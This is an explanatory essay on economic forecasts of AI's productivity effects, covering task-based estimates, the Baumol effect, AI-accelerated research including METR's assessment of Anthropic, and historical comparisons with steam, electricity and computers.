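Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs forecast about 16% more output per hour after ten years. They did not use this formula, but we can work out what inputs it would need to give the same result. With Acemoglu's conversion between TFP and output, a 16% rise needs a TFP gain of about 9.1%. Dividing that by the labour share of 53.5% shows that AI would have to save about 17% of all the labour in the economy. Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of 1.2% (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27), and Aghion and Bunel's imply 12%.

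The table gives the share of exposed work in which firms would have to use AI to reach that 17%.

| Work exposed | AI saves 40% of labour | AI saves 60% | AI saves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Acemoglu) | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 25% (Hatzius and colleagues) | impossible | impossible | 85% |
| 40% (Arnon) | impossible | 71% | 53% |
| 60% (Aghion and Bunel) | 71% | 47% | 36% |

Savings of 40%, as in the writing experiment, are enough to meet the forecast only if AI can help with well over 40% of all work and most firms use it for that work. If AI can help with less, it would have to do most of that work itself. This is closer to what Hatzius and colleagues assumed, since their 25% refers to work that AI could automate. Even then, firms would have to hand about two thirds of that work to AI, and the workers who had been doing it would have to find equally productive things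 to do. The forecast is less demanding than it looks in one respect, because its ten years start only once AI is widely adopted.

### How the inputs have aged

The exposure scores date from the time of GPT-4, and agents can now do things that few people expected of AI then. But the scores also allow for software that developers might build on top of language models, so later progress has partly caught up with what they assumed. Physical work still limits exposure, which Arnon puts at 76% for office and administrative jobs, 9% for construction and 3% for cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds.

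Test results are an uncertain basis for raising the scores. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that AI systems soon reached the top of early benchmarks such as bar exams, but that doing well on them doesn't necessarily mean a model can complete tasks on the job. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete is closer to real work, but it focuses on software engineering and machine learning.

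Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used records of nearly all US employers to test whether output was higher in industries and states whose occupations were more exposed. One standard deviation more exposure, roughly the step from the middle of the ranking to the top sixth, went with 7% more output. This supports the scores, but the difference appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT. Johnston and Makridis attribute it to earlier AI tools for businesses. The pandemic may also explain part of it, because exposed work is mostly office work, which moved online at that time, and their controls for each industry and each state may not remove all of that effect. The 7% is a difference between groups, so it doesn't measure the gain for the whole economy.

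The profitable share of 23% looks more dated. It applies to computer vision, for which a firm often has to build a system around its own cameras and products, whereas a language model comes ready to use at a monthly price. Costs have also fallen faster than Acemoglu allowed for. In his more favourable scenario, costs fall by 10% a year, a rate he called "quite aggressive", and 30% of exposed tasks become profitable. Haskel (2026) reports price falls of 30% for AI services after adjusting for quality, comparable to computer hardware in the 1990s and 2000s. A firm's other costs, such as checking the output and retraining staff, don't fall as fast, so the profitable share will rise more slowly than prices drop.

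Adoption has also increased. Acemoglu noted that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and thought this unlikely to change quickly, but by late 2026 about a quarter of them used it. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms using AI use it lightly, so this doesn't mean that firms use AI for a quarter of exposed work. The speed of adoption can make a large difference by itself. Katz and Jung, in *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI*, cite estimates by Filippucci and colleagues in which slow adoption adds 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and rapid adoption adds 1.28.

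The evidence on savings is mixed. Better models save more time on the same task, but most trials in which people did their own work found smaller gains than the 40% from assigned writing tasks. Acemoglu also expects later gains to come from harder tasks. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome, as resetting a password does. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn because many factors interact and nobody has a large, reliable record of correct diagnoses. Without such a record, AI has to learn from what doctors usually do, so it tends to perform like an average doctor.

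By this test, 73% of exposed work is easy. For the remaining hard tasks, Acemoglu assumes that AI saves 7% of labour costs, half the gain in the customer support study. This lowers the estimated ten-year TFP gain from 0.66% to 0.53%. The distinction between easy and hard tasks fits the evidence that AI helps most with clear, self-contained work, but Acemoglu acknowledges that the 7% is a guess. Even if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would fall only to about 0.48%, so this objection matters much less than the disagreement over exposure.

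A survey of South Korean workers provides a rough check on the product of all these inputs. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI will save 1.2% of all labour after ten years. By the workers' own estimates, it was already saving 1.4% across the whole workforce in mid-2025, though without a measurable increase in output. The 0.66% that Acemoglu described as a likely upper bound now looks too low for the savings themselves, though perhaps not for what reaches GDP.

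If exposure is 40%, half of exposed work becomes profitable to do with AI, and the saving stays at 27%, the formula gives a TFP gain of 2.9% over ten years and about 5% more output per hour. That is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate and less than a third of Goldman Sachs's. Aghion and Bunel assume the profitable share is one half, but no one has yet measured it well for language models.

The headline figures have barely changed. Katz and Jung give Acemoglu's estimate as 0.71%, apparently from an early draft, but the published version has 0.66%. In November 2026 the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, still listed the 0.66% estimate and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%, next to a calculator that lets visitors enter their own inputs. Goldman Sachs kept its estimate of 1.5 points in a later article. Arnon plans to update the Penn Wharton projection as more data arrive.

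### New products and very large savings

Adding up savings on existing tasks leaves out anything AI makes possible for the first time. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks, including better ways of organising production, could add more than all the savings on old ones. The estimate omits them because their size is hard to predict and Acemoglu doubts that AI developers are aiming at them. It also omits faster scientific research, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to have large effects within ten years. Arnon also leaves out new products and changes in quality. These omissions are serious. For example, the Chinese online sellers whose sales rose by half grew mainly because more customers ordered from them, and a sum of labour savings would miss that growth.

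Acemoglu replies that some new activities raise GDP while making people worse off. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using Instagram or TikTok, but would also pay $19 a month to have everyone in their network leave. Acemoglu treats the $19 as the harm that comes with each $53 of revenue. If AI enabled such activities worth 2% of GDP, measured output would rise by 2% while welfare fell by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative. It is a reason to doubt that some gains in GDP make people better off, but it doesn't show that most new products would be harmful.

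Another objection is that Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, while AI may bring large ones. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Acemoglu sets at about 0.5. Suppose tasks making up 20% of all costs become cheaper and workers can move freely to other tasks. The table compares the gain in output given by the simple rule (20% × the fall in cost) with the exact gain.

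| Fall in cost | Simple rule | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| 80% | 16% | 19% | 26% | 38% |
| 100% (free) | 20% | 25% | 56% | no limit |

For small savings, the rule is accurate whatever the elasticity. With Acemoglu's inputs, the exact gain is between 0.66% and 0.72%, so this objection doesn't undermine his estimate. The objection matters for forecasts in which AI takes over whole tasks at almost no cost. In those cases, the rule underestimates the gain if workers can move to the tasks that still need them. If they can't, those tasks become weak links that limit the gain.

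The rule can also greatly overstate the gain if a forecaster enters the rise in productivity instead of the fall in cost. When cost falls by 80%, productivity rises by 400%, to five times its original level. Multiplying 20% by 400% would give a gain of 80%, more than twice the highest exact figure in that row.

### The Baumol effect

Even if AI keeps raising productivity quickly in some sectors, its contribution to overall economic growth can fade. When a sector becomes more productive, its prices fall relative to others. If customers respond by buying only a little more, they spend a smaller share of their income on what it sells. Overall growth then depends more on sectors where productivity rises slowly, such as nursing care or haircuts. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. The classic case is farming, where productivity has risen enormously. People in rich countries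 now spend so little of their income on farm products that doubling farm productivity again would hardly change GDP.

Suppose AI raises productivity growth to 5% a year in sectors that make up half of all spending, while productivity in the other sectors continues to grow by 1%. By Hulten's theorem, aggregate productivity at first grows by 3% a year (½ × 5 + ½ × 1). If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.2, the value Acemoglu uses for consumers' choices between sectors, then after 20 years the fast sectors' share of spending falls to 35% and aggregate growth slows to 2.4%. After 40 years, the share is 22% and aggregate growth is 1.9%, even though productivity in the fast sectors still grows by 5% a year.

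*Miracle or Myth?* adds up gains by sector in a model where workers, capital and relative prices can adjust. It concludes that uneven gains across sectors could reduce the aggregate gain through the Baumol effect, according to the abstract quoted by the economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. Forecasts that keep each sector's share of GDP fixed miss this effect.

In Arnon's projection, the shares move the other way. Sectors exposed to AI, such as software and professional services, have been growing faster than the rest of the economy, and Arnon expects this to continue. This growth and an increase in the profitable share raise the part of GDP that AI affects from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades. Because these sectors also have faster productivity growth of their own, the shift toward them permanently adds a little less than 0.04 points a year.

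Whether spending on a service rises or falls when its price drops depends on demand. If a 10% fall in the price of legal advice leads people to buy 20% more of it, spending on lawyers rises. If they buy only 3% more, it falls. Customers have so far wanted more and more software, but there is less reason to expect the same of bookkeeping or tax returns. Shares of spending usually change too little over ten years for this to matter much, but over several decades it could determine whether large productivity gains in office work still raise overall growth.

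### The software engineering channel

Software engineering is a useful case for this kind of forecast because it has unusually good data on both tasks and output. It could also affect the economy by much more than its own size suggests, since nearly every industry uses software. In *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, a working paper from September, Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate how much AI affects the whole economy through software engineering alone.

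The direct part of the channel follows from Hulten's theorem. For every 1% of GDP spent on developing software, a 30% rise in developers' productivity adds about 0.3% to TFP. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools together raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%, so a forecaster who treated commits as output would get a direct effect six times as large as one who used releases.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar loss inside companies. They studied 300 million records, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the gains did not fully carry over to firms' software output. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent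 back a larger share of changes for revision. This is firmer evidence for a weak link than the shrinking gains on GitHub alone, because Chen and Stratton could observe the stage that slowed the work.

The indirect part of the channel is the effect on firms that use software. If software becomes cheaper or better, they will buy more of it and may change how they work. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, estimate that software products and software research contributed half of the 2% average annual growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. That 1 percentage point a year covers software of every kind, most of which had nothing to do with generative AI, so it indicates how much software can add to productivity growth but not how much AI has added.

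A 30% rise in releases is a one-time change in level, so it would be a mistake to multiply that percentage point by 30% and add 0.3 points to annual growth. To raise growth year after year, AI would have to keep making developers more productive, and review would have to speed up as well.

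## Faster invention: the case for much larger gains

Adding up savings on existing tasks can't produce the largest forecasts. Using generous inputs, Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would raise TFP by 6.8% over ten years, whereas growth of 10% a year would make the economy 2.6 times as large in that time. Predictions on that scale assume that AI will also speed up research. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues call innovations that make research more efficient "inventions in the method of invention". These raise growth for longer than ordinary innovations do, and Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is one of them.

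The argument for much faster growth has four steps:

1. AI increases the amount of research that gets done.
2. A shortage of experiments, data or people does not hold that research back.
3. The new ideas reach production.
4. The gains compound, because a richer economy with better AI does still more research.

### Ideas get harder to find

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the flow of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas people already have. Jones and Tonetti use this one:

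new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^ϕ

R is research effort, Q is the stock of ideas, and q is the productivity of research. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice as many ideas. The exponent ϕ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, as calculus did for physicists, and negative if the easy discoveries are already gone.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research effort had risen steeply while growth had not. Doubling the density of computer chips on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The increase in research effort has therefore only kept growth steady.

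Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and ϕ to −2, based on work by Bloom and colleagues. The growth rate of ideas is then q × R ÷ Q³, so once the stock of ideas has doubled, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times the effort.

A single improvement in research therefore doesn't raise growth permanently. Suppose research effort rises by 3% a year, which keeps the stock of ideas growing by 1%, and AI then doubles the productivity of research overnight. The stock of ideas at first grows by 2% a year. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth slips to 1.6% after ten years and 1.1% after fifty. In the end the stock of ideas is 26% larger than it would have been (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). Growth stays high only if AI keeps making research more productive, which is why the fourth step matters so much.

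### Full automation and the last human tasks

The feedback is strongest if machines do all the work. Today, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns, because a worker has only so much use for another computer. If machines did every task, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and nothing would slow the build-up of capital:

growth of capital = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

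Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and produces 0.4 units of output per unit of capital. Its capital then grows by 3% a year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05). If new ideas double the output per unit of capital, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). If machines also do the research, more machines lead to more ideas, which lead to better machines. In some versions of the model, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is impossible, so the result shows only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model, such as energy or land, stopped it.

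The outcome is very different if people must still do some essential tasks. If machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can't do the other 5%, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

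Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With the same elasticity, output would rise by less than 20%, assuming the amount of labor in other work stays fixed. If the people whose jobs AI took over could move freely into the remaining work, the same production function would give a gain of nearly 80%. That would be a one-time gain, equal to about 30 years of growth at 2%.

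### How quickly growth could rise

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas lead to more automation and automation leads to more ideas, to see how fast this feedback might work. They argue that most past growth came from handing more tasks to machines. They estimate that if the US had automated no further tasks after 1950, it would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

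They run two versions of the model. One continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector.

| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy like the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
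| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

If the past pattern continues, keeping a few tasks for people forever makes no visible difference for about 75 years. The computer version puts growth in 2020 at 4.2%, which did not happen, so its dates are best read as years after some future break. Even after that break, growth takes decades to explode. Jones argues that growth speeds up only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

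Growth explodes only if a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises income per person by more than 1%, because each round of growth then leads to a larger one. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95% for the past pattern and 2.06% for the computer version. At 0.95%, growth would still rise slowly towards 19% a year in the very long run, but at 0.90% the limit would be only 9%, so the exact limit means little.

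The historical estimates behind these numbers are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

A more basic limitation is that the model automates research at the same pace as everything else. Many people in the AI industry expect AI to take over AI research first, long before nursing or construction. If they are right, the production of new ideas could speed up well before the rest of the economy does.

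### The evidence from AI research

AI research should show the effect early, because much of it is programming and its experiments run on computers. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

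METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

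That 80% is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AI companies can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new technique can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

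Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, according to company figures reported by gentic.news. Anthropic's figures also show that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

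To estimate the true gain, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). Because research also needs computing power for experiments, overall progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody would otherwise have written.

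Kwa also argues that the elasticity must be at least 0.5. At 0.3, an eightfold increase in code would mean that AI had made coding more than a hundred times faster and that researchers now spent under 4% of their time on it. The 0.5 minimum conflicts with the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues inferred from GitHub. Kwa assumes that the new code is as useful as the old, so the true elasticity could be lower, but the argument is still a good reason not to apply the GitHub estimate to AI research.

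Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts instead from METR's finding that the pace of AI progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Because the easier ideas are now running out sooner, Cotra puts the speedup needed today at about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

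Both calculations are rough, and under Kwa's assumptions a 3.5-fold speedup of researchers would be enough to double the pace of progress. But both suggest that AI speeds up researchers much more than it speeds up research. The second step of the argument is therefore only partly true, even in a field where experiments need no laboratory.

It is unclear how long the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI to become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even if that happens,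 AI would have to speed up research in other fields before it could transform the whole economy.

### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics is the most favourable of those other fields for AI, because the work needs no laboratory, patients or permission, and a computer can check every step of a proof. Carollo and colleagues cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as one sign that AI is already speeding up research in general. OpenAI published the solution in September 2026, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

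Medicine is much less favourable. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which Carollo and colleagues also cite, predicts the shape of a protein. Establishing that shape by experiment can take months or years, so the predictions help researchers find molecules that might work as drugs. But researchers still have to test those molecules in the laboratory and then in people, and wait to see whether patients get better.

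Suppose it takes two years to find a promising molecule and eight years to test it. If AI makes the search instant, a new drug still takes eight years, so development time falls by only a fifth. AI would help more by choosing better candidates. If one candidate in ten now passes its trials and AI raises that to two in ten, testing the same number of candidates would produce twice as many drugs. The success rate in trials is therefore much better evidence of faster medical progress than the number of molecules AI proposes.

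### From discoveries to GDP

A proof or a program raises productivity only when somebody uses it to produce more or to make something better. Engineers already design aircraft with approximate solutions to the equations of fluid flow, and a proof that the exact equations can produce infinite speeds doesn't make those designs cheaper. A new drug has to be approved, manufactured and prescribed, and people have to start using new software.

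Even when ideas reach production quickly, the industry that uses them may be small. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year, but they found only small effects on aggregate productivity so far. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the tasks software performs became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. Larger gains would require cheap software and better AI to change how other industries work.

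Several kinds of evidence could show this happening. Research outside AI would yield more for the same effort, reversing the decline that Bloom and colleagues found in fields such as computer chips, crop yields and medicine. For example, each dollar of drug research would produce more successful drugs. TFP would then rise in the industries that use the discoveries, such as drug manufacturing and farming, and not only among software companies. Growth would stay high, or keep rising, after most firms had adopted AI.

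## What steam, electricity and computers did to productivity

The forecasts so far are based on what AI can do, either on existing tasks or in research. Another argument is based on history. Steam, electricity and computers brought their largest productivity gains long after people first used them, so if AI is similar, weak results today are no reason to expect weak results later. The record supports part of this argument. Gains from all three technologies were delayed, but the delay ranged from about 25 to 80 years, and the gains differed widely in size and in how long they lasted.

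### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the three criteria for a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper: wide use, continual improvement and further inventions by its users. These further inventions are the main reason to expect large gains that arrive late. Electric motors saved factories some energy, but owners gained far more by designing new factories around them. Such inventions also increase demand for the core technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it, and the improvements make more inventions worthwhile.

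The criteria for a general purpose technology set no minimum size for the gain and no time limit, and economists have applied them generously. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) discuss a list by Richard Lipsey and co-authors that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and worry that history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions. Few people would credit lasers with a boom in national productivity, so if lasers belong on the list, a technology can meet the criteria without causing a boom.

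### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates what steam added to British labour productivity growth by adapting the growth-accounting identity. Workers had more steam power to work with, and better engines supplied that power at a lower cost:

contribution of steam = (steam capital's share of income × growth of steam power per worker) + yearly cost saving from better engines, as a share of GDP

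Steam engines in factories and mines added 0.14 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1870 and 1910. Of this, 0.09 points came from the growth in steam power per worker, which is 3.9% a year multiplied by the engines' 2.2% share of national income. The other 0.05 points came from cheaper steam power. The annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, which saved about £38 million on the 9.66 million horsepower in use. That was 1.8% of GDP, spread over 40 years.

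Crafts made a similar estimate for railways. The table gives contributions in percentage points a year.

| Period | Engines in factories and mines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

For 60 years after Watt's patent, steam hardly affected national productivity. Crafts puts the lag before its main impact at about 80 years. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), the version published a year later, places the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Over the whole 150 years, steam's contributions add up to a rise of about 23% in output per worker. Without steam, investors would have put their money into something else, so the 23% doesn't measure what Britain would have lost. The figures also leave out indirect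 effects, such as the gains from factories clustering in cities, which Crafts thinks may have mattered after 1850.

The delay came mostly from the inefficiency of early steam engines. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a mid-19th-century high-pressure engine did with 5, and for many purposes a waterwheel remained cheaper. Water still supplied as much power as steam in 1830. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

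Reorganisation seems to have played little part. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, notes that when American factories switched from water to steam, they changed their layouts far less than they later did for electricity. So steam is a precedent for a long delay, but it gives little support to the idea that firms must redesign their work before a new technology pays off.

### Electricity and the redesign of the factory

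Electricity is the best evidence for that idea. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. In 1990 the Stanford economic historian Paul David used this history in "The Dynamo and the Computer", a short paper on why computers had not yet done much for productivity. According to History News Network's summary of his argument, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

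In Devine's account, a steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

Manufacturers first used electricity simply to replace the steam engine, with a large motor turning the same shafts. From the 1890s some factories adopted "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Each machine got its own motor only with "unit drive", which became the most common method in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

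Unit drive was worthwhile mainly because it removed the shafts that had carried power to the machines. A factory could then place its machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, use lighter buildings and add new departments without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The exact figures are uncertain because he was summarising manufacturers' own estimates. Energy savings mattered less, because fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Even halving that would have saved 1.5% at most.

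Productivity in US manufacturing grew much faster in the 1920s, as electric motors spread through factories. The motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Between 1919 and 1929, output per hour rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital rose by 52% after falling for 40 years. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before the 1920s and by more than 5% a year during the 1920s. Its growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

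The wait had several causes. Factories built for shafts and belts still worked, so few owners would scrap them early. Most machine tools were designed for belts until after the First World War. Electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. The redesign therefore spread mainly through new factories, and conditions in the 1920s favored building them.

David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to electricity. European immigration had largely stopped during the war, and new laws then kept it low. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. More of those workers had been to high school, and they could learn one new routine after another. Henry Ford's assembly line was also spreading, partly because Ford publicised how it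 worked.

A comparison with Britain suggests that these conditions mattered a great deal, because the two countries came to use electricity in factories to about the same extent but got very different gains from it. British factories electrified later but faster, and caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. Output per unit of capital also rose in every British manufacturing group. But TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience with high wages and that American schools produced more of the workers the new factories needed. Britain had also overvalued its currency and lost export markets, which may have contributed to the difference.

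### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth had slowed since the early 1970s, while businesses were buying more and more computers. This became known as the Solow paradox.

David and Wright reply that there were fewer computers than there seemed to be. Computers and related office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services of US business equipment in 1979 and about 14% by 1990. In the late 1980s, the US economy was about as far along in adopting computers as American factories had been in adopting electricity around 1900. The personal computer's general-purpose design may also have slowed progress, because each business had to adapt it to its own tasks, as businesses must also do with chatbots.

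Growth accounting counts the gains from using computers as capital deepening and the gains from making better ones as TFP. The table gives Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates, as Crafts reports them, for US businesses outside farming. The figures are in percentage points a year, and information technology (IT) covers computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

| Source of growth | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
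|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

By these figures, computers were already affecting productivity when Solow made his remark. Between 1974 and 1990, IT added 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which was half the total and more than steam ever added in Britain. Part of that lead comes from how US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts estimates that this adds less than 0.2 points. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) concludes that the true paradox is why economists expected more from computers sooner.

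IT also accounts for all of the acceleration in the late 1990s. Labour productivity growth rose by 0.89 points between the last two periods, while the contribution of IT rose by 0.92. Much of this came from the industries that made the equipment. They produced only 2.5% of output, so their TFP must have grown by about 30% a year to add 0.77 points. A country that imported its computers would have missed most of that contribution.

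If reorganisation had made ordinary businesses much more productive, as it did in the factories of the 1920s, the gain should appear under "everything else", but that line hardly changes. Something else may have offset the gain, or the gain may have come after 2001. Up to then, the computer boom came from better computers and heavy investment in them, and the accounts contain no clear sign of a wider transformation.

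The boom lasted about nine years. Labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, about twice the rate of the 2010s, according to Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group. An extra 1.5 percentage points a year for nine years raises output per hour by about 14%, close to the 16% that Goldman Sachs forecast for AI. Businesses kept buying computers after 2004, and smartphones and fast internet spread to most of the population, but productivity growth did not return to its earlier rate in the following decade.

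### Does AI meet the criteria?

Baily and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, tested generative AI against the three criteria and concluded that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

AI is spreading quickly and has reached most sectors, but outside a few of them it is not yet part of most people's daily work. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, though only 13% used it daily. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors.

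The case for continuing improvement is the strongest. Developers halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months up to 2024. The price of a unit of computing on ordinary graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, fell by a factor of almost 60 between 2007 and 2024. By comparison, the cost of steam power in a British textile mill fell by a factor of five between 1830 and 1910. But Baily and colleagues note that developers have already used much of the most informative text, and that adding noisier text helps less.

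It is hardest to judge whether AI leads its users to further inventions. Baily and colleagues list many inventions that build on generative AI, such as assistants inside office software, agents that handle medical paperwork, and tools that help robots find their way around. Most of these connect AI to existing work, so they are more like using an electric motor to turn a factory's old shafts than like redesigning the factory. Baily and colleagues call it an open question whether the necessary reorganisation will happen. Firms that were digital from the start adopted earlier forms of AI most readily because they had less to change. The US small-business data fit this pattern. Among firms that used AI regularly, revenue rose at younger ones but not clearly at older ones.

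Baily and colleagues also ask whether generative AI is an invention in the method of invention, like the microscope. They identify four ways it could help researchers:

- **Observation:** it can fill in missing data or sharpen an image from an imperfect telescope.
- **Analysis:** it can extract patterns from large bodies of text that were previously impractical to study.
- **Organisation:** simulations of a drug trial or a factory could let smaller teams do work that once needed a large institution.
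- **Communication:** it can draft grant applications and literature reviews, although checking the drafts may take up the time saved.

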